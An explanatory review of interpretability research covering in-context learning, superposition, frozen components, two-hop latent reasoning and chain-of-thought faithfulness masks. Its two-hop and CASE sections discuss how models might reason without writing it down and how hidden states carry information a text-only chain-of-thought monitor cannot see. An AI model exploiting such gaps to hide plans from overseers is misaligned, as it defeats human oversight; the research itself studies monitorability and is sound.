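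The same caution applies to the evidence from training. Shen and colleagues examined versions of GPT-J saved between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. The weights kept changing over this period, while the model's in-context learning with eight examples stayed about the same on four language tasks. They concluded that many weight settings produce this ability, so a proof about one setting is not enough. That is correct, though all of these settings could still run the same algorithm. The factor η/N in the construction is more of a problem, because N, the number of examples, varies from prompt to prompt while the weights stay fixed. The factor is also infinite when there are no examples.

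Shen and colleagues' argument from example order does not depend on how the model's weights were set. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B the same eight news-classification examples in prompts with ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. Order mattered much less when they fine-tuned the model on the examples instead.

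They also compared the outputs directly. A model with up to eight examples in its prompt differed from one fine-tuned on the same examples in its accuracy, in its ten most likely next words and in the probabilities of those words. Fine-tuning needed far more data to do well:

| Task | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.69 |
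| CB (inference) | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| RTE (inference) | 0.36 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning on 512 examples was about as accurate as in-context learning with only a few. The gap between the two methods was about the same in models from 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

### Two meanings of gradient descent

In the construction, gradient descent updates a small linear model that is only implicit in the calculations, whereas Shen and colleagues used it to fine-tune LLaMa-7B itself. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that the literature uses one term for both. The claim that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the whole model, which they call the strong correspondence, comes from a 2023 paper by Dai and colleagues, not from the regression work. The differences in output therefore count mostly against that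 claim. Shen and colleagues also tried to approximate the implicit model by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, where the construction stores W₀, and saw similar gaps. They acknowledge that they could not search everywhere such a model might be.

Deutch and colleagues also answered the argument that in-context learning differs from gradient descent because it is sensitive to the order of examples. They replied that gradient descent is insensitive to order only when it processes all the examples together, and that Dai and colleagues had applied it to one example at a time. The reply is valid, but the two procedures still don't match. Shen and colleagues found in-context learning significantly more sensitive to order than SGD and Adam, two common variants of gradient descent that can process examples in sequence.

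Deutch and colleagues were at least as critical of the strong correspondence itself. Dai and colleagues had reported that fine-tuning and examples in the prompt shift a model's internal activity in similar directions. Their measure rescaled each activity vector to length one before subtracting the model's starting activity. As a result, the starting activity doesn't cancel, and the same remainder in both results makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random shifts can score 0.25 on this measure, when the score should be 0. After they removed the rescaling, the average similarity over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

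They then applied the corrected measure to a network with random weights, which cannot learn in context. The random network scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets. The results were less damaging on a second measure, based on what the model attends to, with the trained model scoring higher on three of the five datasets.

One reason to expect a mismatch is that fine-tuning changes each layer using gradients from later layers, while a layer processing a prompt can use only what earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent that respects this limit by training each layer on its own prediction of the next word. With this version, average similarity rose to 0.167, which is still low. The regression construction avoids the problem because the gradient of a linear model is simple enough for one layer to compute.

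### Where the question stands

Later experiments on newer models also found that in-context learning differs from fine-tuning. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared the two in Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models. Internal activity was fairly similar near the first and last layers but diverged in the middle, where they expect a model to process the examples as a set. When they fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with four billion weights on four sentiment examples, its accuracy was 65%. When they first trained the model to reproduce its own in-context activity and then fine-tuned it, its accuracy was 90%.

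Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared three language models with simple classifiers given the same examples. The models agreed slightly more often with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, than with logistic regression, which learns by gradient descent. Narnoli and Surdeanu take this as evidence that attention behaves more like the nearest-neighbour classifier. However, the two are hard to separate for a single layer because, as Von Oswald and colleagues observe, one step of gradient descent from a weight of zero is the same as adding up the example labels weighted by similarity, as the worked example did with 3 × 2 and 6 × 4. The language models also had knowledge that neither classifier could use. With ten sentiment examples from SST-2, they scored between 90% and 93%, against 72% and 73% for the classifiers.

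Other research looks for the parts of trained language models that are responsible for in-context learning. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt found that in-context learning in larger models depends mainly on a small number of attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task. On this account, the examples identify the task, which the model may already be able to perform. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) still describes the mechanism as an open question. The hand-set construction is well supported for one linear layer trained on regression, but no one has shown that a language model trained on text uses it.

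### Compiled transformers as test beds

Hand-set weights have a second use that does not require trained networks to resemble them, which is to test interpretability methods. These methods try to identify a model's circuits, the sets of components that carry out particular computations. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might, for instance, compute what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Because the user knows which attention heads and neurons do what, they can count how many of the relevant components a method finds and how many irrelevant ones it includes.

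Compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones. Tracr gives every variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, most weights are zero, and components that the program does not need have no effect. Trained networks tend to spread information over many components and to represent more features than they have separate directions for. It is therefore unusually easy to find the circuit in a compiled network by removing components and watching the output. A method that succeeds there can recover a circuit under clean conditions. If it fails, that is a reason to look for a flaw, although a method that relies on statistical patterns in trained weights could fail because compiled weights lack those patterns. Tracr's developers also used gradient descent to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions, which forces variables to share directions.

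InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, also has a known circuit for each model, but its weights come from training. Its builders choose a program and assign each of the program's variables to a part of the network. For example, the program might add two numbers and then compare the sum with a third. During training, they run the network on two inputs, copy the activity that should represent the sum from one run into the other, and reward the network for giving the answer the program would give with the substituted sum. They also penalise any influence from parts outside the chosen circuit. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's do, which makes InterpBench a more realistic test. The circuit is still unusually isolated, because ordinary training doesn't penalise other components for contributing.

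### A hand-built network for names

In 2026, two interpretability researchers used a hand-built network to make a prediction about a trained one. Given a first name and a last name from a list of eight famous athletes, the network had to decide whether they belonged to the same person.

The network has six neurons. Each is assigned a group of four athletes and fires if both the first and last name come from that group. Every athlete belongs to three groups, so a correct pair such as Peyton Manning activates three neurons. Peyton Ruth activates only two, because the names share two groups. A threshold of 2.5 separates the two cases. The network recognises more athletes than it has neurons, which makes it a small example of computation in superposition. The number of neurons needed grows slowly with the number of athletes, and 12 are enough for 64 people.

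The researchers then trained a six-neuron network on the same task, expecting it to have little room for any other solution. A couple of its neurons worked as predicted. The others formed pairs that used subtraction, with each first name assigned a number and the matching last name its negative. If Peyton is +2 and Manning is −2, the sum is 0 and both neurons in the pair output zero. Ruth is −1, so Peyton Ruth gives +1 and one of the two neurons fires, which rejects the name.

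From this they built a second network by hand that uses only subtraction. It needs two neurons for a list of any length, as long as no name appears in two pairs. Training could also find this solution, but it did so reliably only with suitable starting weights or other help, such as extra noise.

The first construction was correct but described only part of the trained network, even with just six neurons and eight names. The researchers suspect that the first method is more common in larger networks, because subtraction detects that a name is valid without recording whose it is, and retrieving facts about the person requires that information. They have not yet tested this.

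## Frozen components

When a builder freezes part of a network, training may fit the rest around it in a way the builder did not foresee. This is how the frozen matrix in the 50-neuron network made it appear to have an ability that it lacked. In another case, researchers froze layers of a language model to test one explanation for its failures, and the result made an ability that such models do have look further out of reach than it was. (Developers most often freeze a whole language model and train small adapters on top of it, which raises different problems.)

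### More features than dimensions

A layer of a network holds information as a list of numbers. It can store each feature, meaning a property of the input such as whether a text is in French, in its own number. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has numbers by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* includes a network that stores five features in two numbers. The directions in such networks often point to the corners of a regular polygon, here a pentagon, which puts neighbouring directions 72° apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are off, reading along a neighbouring direction gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31 instead of 0. The network can remove this false signal by subtracting a threshold. If several features are active at once, the false signals add up and the threshold no longer works, so superposition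 depends on features being sparse, or rarely active.

Computation in superposition is the stronger idea that a network can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The usual nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron applies ReLU once, so 50 neurons would seem to allow at most 50 separate ReLU functions.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) reserves "computation in superposition" for calculations on features already stored in superposition, and uses "compressed computation" for doing more calculations than there are neurons. Braun and colleagues coined the second term for their 50-neuron network. They suspected that its computation depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, but their experiments were inconclusive.

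### A network that scored too well

The input to the 50-neuron network is a list of 100 numbers, most of them zero. The others are drawn evenly from the range −1 to 1. For each input x_i, the network should output

y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i)

A random matrix W_E maps the 100 inputs to a residual stream of 1,000 numbers. The 50 neurons read from the stream and add their results to it, and the transpose of W_E converts the stream back into 100 outputs. W_E is frozen, and training adjusts only the weights into and out of the neurons. The residual connection carries the input directly to the output, so it seems to supply the x_i term, leaving the neurons to compute only the ReLU functions.

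The simplest solution is to give each neuron one function and ignore the other 50. For an ignored function, the average squared error on an active input is

E[ReLU(x)²] = ½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6

Half the functions have an error of 1/6 and the other half have none, so the average error is 1/12, or about 0.0833 per feature. The trained network's average error was about 0.06, and it treated all 100 functions alike. Each neuron seemed to help compute several functions.

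Braun and colleagues froze the embedding to simplify training and make the baseline easier to calculate. They chose a stream of 1,000 numbers because the trained network beat the baseline at that width, while narrower streams did worse. That is a natural choice for finding an example of the phenomenon, but it means they selected the design partly by the score they then needed to explain.

The network was meant to test a new interpretability method, which splits a network's weights into components that each carry out one mechanism. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, which appeared to show that it could separate computations that share neurons.

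### What the neurons were really learning

The embedding gives each input a random vector of length one. Random vectors in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular but not exactly so, and the residual connection therefore returns W_E W_Eᵀ x instead of x. To match the labels, the neurons have to supply the difference:

x + ReLU(x) − W_E W_Eᵀ x = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = 1 − W_E W_Eᵀ

Here 1 is the identity matrix. The diagonal of M is zero, and its other entries are the negated overlaps between pairs of embedding vectors. These entries are typically about 0.03 in size, but every input has 99 of them. Bhagat and colleagues call M a mixing matrix because it adds a little of each input to the targets for all the others. They got the same results when they removed the embedding and the residual connection and trained a plain one-layer network on the labels ReLU(x) + Mx.

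M can make the task easier, although one would expect it to make the task harder because the neurons now have to correct errors as well as compute ReLUs. An invented example with two inputs, of which only one is active at a time, and a single neuron shows how. With clean labels, the neuron can compute one function and ignore the other, which gives a loss of 1/12. It can also respond to both inputs and write half of its value to each output. An input of (1, 0) then gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of the target (1, 0), and the average loss is again 1/12.

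Now let each input also add 0.2 of its value to the other's target. For an input of (1, 0), the target becomes (1, 0.2). A neuron that writes 0.6 to both outputs misses each by only 0.4. On negative inputs it stays silent and misses by 0.2. Positive and negative inputs each contribute a factor of 1/6, as in the baseline, so the loss is

(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) / 6 = 0.06

For mixing of any positive strength m, the best neuron of this kind has a loss of

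(1 − 2m + 3m²) / 12

The loss falls almost linearly at first, reaches its minimum at m = 1/3 and then rises. Mixing helps because it makes the two targets more alike, and one neuron can fit two similar targets better than two different ones. But the neuron still gives the same output whichever input is active, so it has not learned to compute two functions.

Bhagat and colleagues found a curve of the same shape in the full-size network. They trained new networks with the typical size of M's entries set at values from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell almost linearly as the entries grew through small values, then rose again at large ones. With M at zero, the network did not beat the baseline. Filling M with random numbers also gave an advantage, and when the random matrix was symmetric, like the original M, the loss was almost the same as with the real embedding.

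The researchers ran a constraint sweep, repeating the experiment while weakening the suspect part of the design in steps. They learned more this way than they would have by letting training adjust the embedding. A hundred vectors can be exactly perpendicular in 1,000 dimensions, so a trainable embedding could have eliminated M. But some mixing lowers the loss, so training would have favored keeping it, and the false result might have survived.

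The one remaining defence of the original interpretation was Braun and colleagues' supposition that the residual connection helped training find a good solution but was not the source of the advantage. If so, a network that had already found the solution should keep its advantage on clean labels. Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it, and the loss immediately rose to or above the baseline.

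The weights were also evidence that the network used M. The neurons read and wrote mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues, the directions that M scales without reversing. (In the miniature, the only such direction weights both inputs equally, and the neuron uses it.) Bhagat and colleagues also set weights by hand, by splitting M plus the identity matrix into two factors, and the resulting network beat the baseline over a range of mixing strengths. It did not match the trained network, whose workings they have not fully explained. They could still reject the original explanation, because the advantage vanished when they removed M.

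They also resolved the puzzle about sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only on inputs as sparse as those it was trained on, which hid the two kinds of solution. Networks trained with each input active up to about 5% of the time spread all 100 functions over the neurons. Those trained with each input active at least 20% of the time computed half the functions with one neuron each and approximated the rest with a constant offset.

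### The repaired network

In 2026 another team changed the design so that training did produce computation in superposition. They removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero. With only this change, the network learned half of the functions and ignored the others, so they also replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily.

In the miniature, with clean labels and an active input of 1, ignoring one function gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 0.5. Sharing the neuron gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 every time, so the average squared error is the same. With fourth powers, ignoring a function still gives an average error of 0.5, but sharing gives only 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴ = 0.125.

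With 50 neurons, the network can reuse neurons across inputs and still tell the inputs apart. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons. Any two sets share few neurons, and the output weights read each function from roughly the neurons that encode it. To confirm this, the team moved the activity produced by one input onto another input's set of neurons. In every case they tried, the network then responded most strongly at the second input's output. They also built networks by hand from codes of this kind, and the best had a loss only 12% above the trained network's.

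The repaired network handles all 100 functions about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across functions is about 3% of the mean, compared with nearly 100% for a network trained on squared error. The repaired network's outputs are consistently too small, which reduces accuracy but keeps an active input from disturbing the outputs of inactive inputs that share its neurons.

The team then restored the frozen random embedding, still without the residual connection, and training produced the same solution. The embedding was harmless by itself because every path from input to output now ran through trainable weights, which could compensate for the overlaps. A residual connection is also harmless if the embedding vectors are exactly perpendicular, since M is then zero. The combination caused the problem because it created a path with no trainable weights, and the neurons had to correct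 that path's errors. Checking the two choices separately could therefore have missed the problem.

The repair also limits how far results from this network generalize to others. Every loss exponent above 2 that the team tried produced the shared solution, but ordinary squared error did not, and language models train on a different loss. The network shows that gradient descent can find computation in superposition under some conditions, but it is weaker evidence that language models use the same kind of code.

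The network in Newgas found a different one. It receives 100 inputs that are on or off, usually with three of them on, and has to compute the logical AND of all 4,950 pairs with 1,000 neurons. None of its weights are frozen. Training set most of the weights into each neuron to one of two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: those with the higher weight for both inputs (A), for only the first (B₁), for only the second (B₂) and for neither (C). If the letters stand for the typical output of a neuron in each group, the AND of the pair is approximately

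4 × (A + C − B₁ − B₂)

If we add a constant of 0.05 before the ReLU and ignore the other inputs, this equals 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. In practice, the other inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons.

Every neuron in this network contributes to every output, whereas theorists' hand-built solutions to the same problem use weights that are mostly zero. Training produced the dense solution even when there were as many neurons as pairs, enough for each AND to have its own. Two trained networks have therefore computed more functions than they have neurons, one using small sets of neurons and the other using all of them at once. These results strengthen the case that training can produce such computation, but the difference between the two methods is a reason not to assume that a large model uses either one.

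### Two-hop questions

The second case concerns language models. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to retrieve the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. This is a two-hop question, and Lennon is its bridge entity, the intermediate answer that the question does not name. Models have little trouble with such questions when they can write out the intermediate step, but much more with latent reasoning, in which they answer without a chain of thought.

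The difference matters for safety because developers hope to catch harmful plans by monitoring the chain of thought. If models could not combine even two facts without writing them down, they would presumably have to write down anything as complicated as a plan to deceive their developers.

Success on questions about real facts can be misleading, since a model may have seen the answers in its training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing the facts. They generated 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. For 450 of them, they fine-tuned models on both facts and on two-hop questions with answers, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the separate facts and used the two-hop questions for testing. Every question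 appeared in 30 paraphrases.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and answered most of the held-out questions correctly when they used a chain of thought. Without one, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability assigned to the right city, which was about the same as for a random city from the other answers.

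### Forcing the facts into order

One possible explanation was that fine-tuning had stored the two facts in the wrong order across the layers. A model runs through its layers once for each token, so it has to find the spouse before it reaches the layers that store the spouse's birthplace. If fine-tuning stored the birthplace in layer 10 and the marriage in layer 20, the model would find the spouse too late to look up the birthplace.

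Balesni and colleagues tested this by freezing parts of Llama 3 8B. They trained only layers 0–12 on the first facts, then only layers 12–24 on the second facts, and finally all layers on the two-hop questions. They ran these stages twice to limit forgetting. For comparison, they trained another copy in the same stages with no layers frozen. Freezing lowered the test loss slightly, but the loss stayed close to chance, and the model still could not answer the held-out questions.

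There was already reason to doubt the explanation. If fine-tuning scattered facts evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so a model limited only by order should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues next added a loss term that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

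These failures made the limitation look deep, and the paper first appeared under the title *The Two-Hop Curse*. Further experiments led to a different conclusion, because Llama 3 8B answered some of the questions without a chain of thought when the two facts of a triplet appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

The most telling experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained the model on the invented fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Pretraining had covered Scala but never linked it to this person, so the model could not have memorised the answer. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so combining them perfectly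 would have given roughly 64%. The model was therefore clearly capable of latent two-hop reasoning, but did it unreliably.

The first result was a false negative. The models failed when both facts were learned by fine-tuning on separate documents, which is not how language models acquire most of their knowledge. The failure also occurred with no layers frozen, so the freezing experiment did not cause it. But the experiment seemed to rule out a simple explanation, which made the failure look more fundamental. Balesni and colleagues conclude that researchers must guard against spurious failures caused by artificial set-ups, as well as against spurious successes.

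### Why the right order was not enough

Freezing determined which weights could change as the model learned each fact, but not whether the later layers could use what the earlier ones produced. Balesni and colleagues suggested that they could not. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to represent Hay in a form suited to producing the word as an answer. When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the word "Hay" in the input. A two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, requires the model to use the first form as if it were the second.

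In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a similar account in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch. Its training data contained 40,000 artificial facts. Most also appeared in two-hop questions, but 5% appeared only by themselves. The network eventually answered new two-hop questions reliably if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions, but it stayed near chance if that fact had only appeared alone.

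In both cases, the network had represented the bridge entity by layer 5. For single facts, the lower layers had already retrieved the answer by then, and the upper layers did little more than convert it into an output, so they did not have to learn to look up a fact from an internal representation. Training on two-hop questions taught them to do this, but only for the facts in those questions.

Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers, from layer 5 on, presenting the isolated facts as internal activity instead of as words. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had failed, even though the extra training contained no two-hop questions. The procedure resembles the second stage of the Llama experiment, which also trained later layers on the second facts. The important difference is that the Llama experiment presented those facts as words.

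This account also fits the success with Scala. During pretraining, the model had probably seen many texts in which it had to identify a programming language from context and then recall something about it. The new fact was the first hop, and the small transformer could also handle a new first hop after enough training.

Other work suggests that exposure to such contexts matters more than whether a fact comes from fine-tuning or pretraining. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. For some of these people, the data also included texts that combined two facts. With the best mixture of texts, models answered 76% of new two-hop questions about this group correctly. For people who appeared only in plain biographies, accuracy never exceeded 2%, even in models that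 answered 97% of the single-fact questions about them. They conclude that exposure during pretraining is necessary, although they tested only standard transformers with up to 774 million weights.

The freezing experiment also relied on the assumption that models resolve earlier hops in earlier layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B by decoding the models' internal activity while they answered real questions with two to four hops. For two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer. In Llama 3, the bridge entity was readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions the order reversed, with the final answer readable at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at 5.6. The assumption was therefore reasonable for the experiment on Llama, but a version with longer chains would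 have forced the model into an order it does not normally follow.

### Latent reasoning in 2026

The models that failed on the invented triplets date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at latent reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) reports results on questions about real facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which a certain person died. Greenblatt chose combinations unlikely to appear in training data and arranged the questions so that guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

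| Model | Two-hop questions correct | Three-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models Greenblatt tested were at or near chance on four-hop questions. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts in which the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. This filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more tokens over which to compute. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17%, so a detail of the prompt could nearly double the score on the same questions. The Gemini scores are somewhat less certain because users cannot switch off the model's reasoning, and Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly.

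Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports consistent results from a broader measurement, covering 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes. The time a person needs for questions that the best models answer at this rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

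In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops, some involving fairly obscure facts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed two or three. One question leads from the city of Ulm through a river, a capital, its airport and an inventor to a chemical element. Astra answered it correctly 62% of the time and Sol 4%. The test was informal, but Subramani made up many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training.

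The small models in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) are also a poor guide to what larger models can do, even though they were trained from scratch with no frozen parts and no invented facts. They had up to eight billion weights and were pretrained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The two-hop test put all the facts in the prompt: three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them. Guessing would score 33.3%. The largest transformers scored about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

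Part of Astra's improvement may come from its looped transformer architecture, which passes activity through the same layers more than once. Subramani suggests that this gives it several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. Looping had a similar benefit in the small transformer studied by Zhang and colleagues. The same weights had to process both words and internal representations, so the network came to represent the two in similar ways. Accuracy rose to 84% on questions in which neither fact had appeared in a two-hop question before, and to 66% on a version with real facts from Wikidata.

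However, looping does not always help. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the bridge entity could have appeared in other two-hop training questions even if the fact to be looked up had not. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a stricter test in which the bridge entity appears in no two-hop training example, as was also true of the held-out triplets. An ordinary looped transformer answered almost none of these questions correctly. Zhang and Chen designed looped networks that pass the bridge entity to the second loop in the same form as an input word. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the networks improved at first and then got worse, although they could still recall both facts.

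## Attention masks and blocked gradients

Freezing limits which weights training can change. An attention mask prevents some tokens from attending directly to others, but information from the masked tokens can still reach them through the tokens in between.

### An answer that has to go through the reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought tells a monitor little if the model's answer doesn't depend on it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, tried to enforce this dependence with a mask. Let z be the question, x the written reasoning and y the answer. An ordinary language model has both z and x in view when it writes y, so it can ignore its reasoning and answer straight from the question. Wang and colleagues call the reasoning faithful if the question affects the answer only through the reasoning:

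p(y | z, x) = p(y | x)

In other words, answer and question are independent given the reasoning.

CASE has two parts. The first is fine-tuning on examples in which the answer follows the reasoning even when the question points elsewhere. In some examples, the reasoning leads to a wrong answer that the model has to give. In others, the question includes a misleading hint or is missing, and the model has to give the answer that the reasoning supports. The second part is the mask, which prevents every answer token from attending to the question in any layer while the finished model writes its answer.

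The leak is in the reasoning itself. The model had the question in view when it wrote each word of the reasoning, so its hidden state for that word (the list of numbers it computes at that position) can contain information about the question that the word does not reveal. If h stands for the hidden states at all the reasoning positions, the mask guarantees that

p(y | z, h) = p(y | h)

This resembles the faithfulness condition, but h depends on z as well as on x. Suppose a model wrote "Let me think about this" in response to every question. The text would be useless to a reader, but the hidden states at those five words could contain the answer, and the answer tokens could attend to them. The second equation would hold and the first would fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mask leaves this information in place. They count it as passing through the chain of thought, which describes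 the computation fairly but doesn't help a monitor who sees only the text.

The direct path also remains partly open. On multiple-choice questions, the answer tokens can still attend to the options. On true-or-false questions, the mask covers only 80% of the question's tokens, because a full mask might hide which statement the model has to judge.

### How much of the faithfulness comes from the mask

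Wang and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion weights on four sets of questions. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the reasoning with dots, cut it short, or swapped it for reasoning that led to another answer, each of which should change a faithful model's answer. They also changed the question while keeping the reasoning, which should leave a faithful model's answer the same. They combined the four measures into one score between 0 and 1. CASE had the best score in all 12 pairings of model and question set, on average 37% above the best competing method. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, about the same as the strongest competitors'.

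They also tried each part of CASE separately. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

| Version | Accuracy | Answers changed when dots replace the reasoning | Answers changed when the question changes | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% | 0.627 |
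| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 0.646 |

The mask accounts for most of the improvement. Without fine-tuning, it raised the combined score in all 12 pairings, while fine-tuning without the mask lowered the score in seven.

Much of this gain follows from the design. When the mask hides the question and dots replace the reasoning, the model has little information besides the answer options. If it guessed at random among four options, about 75% of its answers would change, however faithful it had been before. A figure of 61% or 64% is therefore weak evidence about the model. Both figures are a little below 75%, perhaps because some options are easy to rule out, or because the hidden states at the dots carried some information about the question.

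The scores do not extend to the same model with the mask switched off. After fine-tuning, the unmasked Llama model kept its answer 92% of the time when dots replaced its reasoning. The masked model's high accuracy shows that the reasoning positions and the options contain enough information to answer most of these questions, but a model that can answer this way may not normally do so. In the original Llama model, the dots changed 4.2% of answers on ARC-Easy and 39.6% on LogiQA, a much harder set of logic problems, so how much it relies on its reasoning depends on the questions.

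Results on true-or-false questions hint that a masked question can still affect the answer through the reasoning positions. Wang and colleagues varied the masked share of the question from 0% to 100%. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed 33% of answers with no masking and 95% with full masking. Changing the question should have had less effect as the masked share grew, but the proportion of answers it changed rose from 23% to 65%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model losing access to the statement it has to judge. The model would then have to guess, but if no information about the changed question got through, two guesses between true and false would differ at most half the time. The 65% figure therefore suggests that some information did get through, unless many of the answers were invalid.

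Deleting the question closes the leak. After writing its reasoning, the model processes that text again without the question and then answers. The fine-tuned Llama model scored 93.8% on ARC-Easy and 85.6% on the harder ARC-Challenge this way, compared with 94.4% and 86.8% with the mask. The written reasoning was therefore nearly sufficient, and the leak cannot have contributed much to accuracy on these questions. Oddly, the combined faithfulness score on ARC-Easy fell from 0.646 to 0.374, partly because replacing the reasoning with dots now changed only 37% of the answers. A model with neither the question nor the reasoning should rarely be able to reproduce its answer, so these scores are difficult to interpret. Wang and colleagues prefer the mask because it preserves the hidden states the model formed with the question in view, but a monitor who reads only the text cannot see the information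 in those states.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The mask in CASE acts on a model that has already been trained. A network trained under a constraint on attention can adapt to it, and may learn a different algorithm as a result. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this in small transformers that learned addition modulo 59. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

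In the networks they analysed most closely, training placed the numbers around circles. On one such circle, the number a has the coordinates

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

where k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. A network usually has several circles with different values of k.

Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had found that a standard transformer solves this task by adding angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. It uses the identities

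cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

On a clock face with each hour worth 30°, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The score for each candidate answer c is cos w(a+b−c), which is highest when c is correct.

The identities multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the input and multiply the values that a token takes in. Zhong and colleagues removed this ability by making attention uniform, so that every token takes in all tokens equally. The later layers then receive only a sum of the two points and have to compute the answer from that.

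It can do so with what they call the Pizza algorithm. The point halfway between E_a and E_b is

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

This midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the sum, so the network only has to double the angle. For 10 and 3 on the clock face, the midpoint is at about (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling that gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock again. The network can do this without multiplying inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and it can build absolute values from ReLUs.

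The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that the Clock does not. Its score for candidate c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The first factor shrinks as the two numbers move towards opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though they sum to 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a network with uniform attention, it got 33% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91% right and a network with learned attention got 100%.

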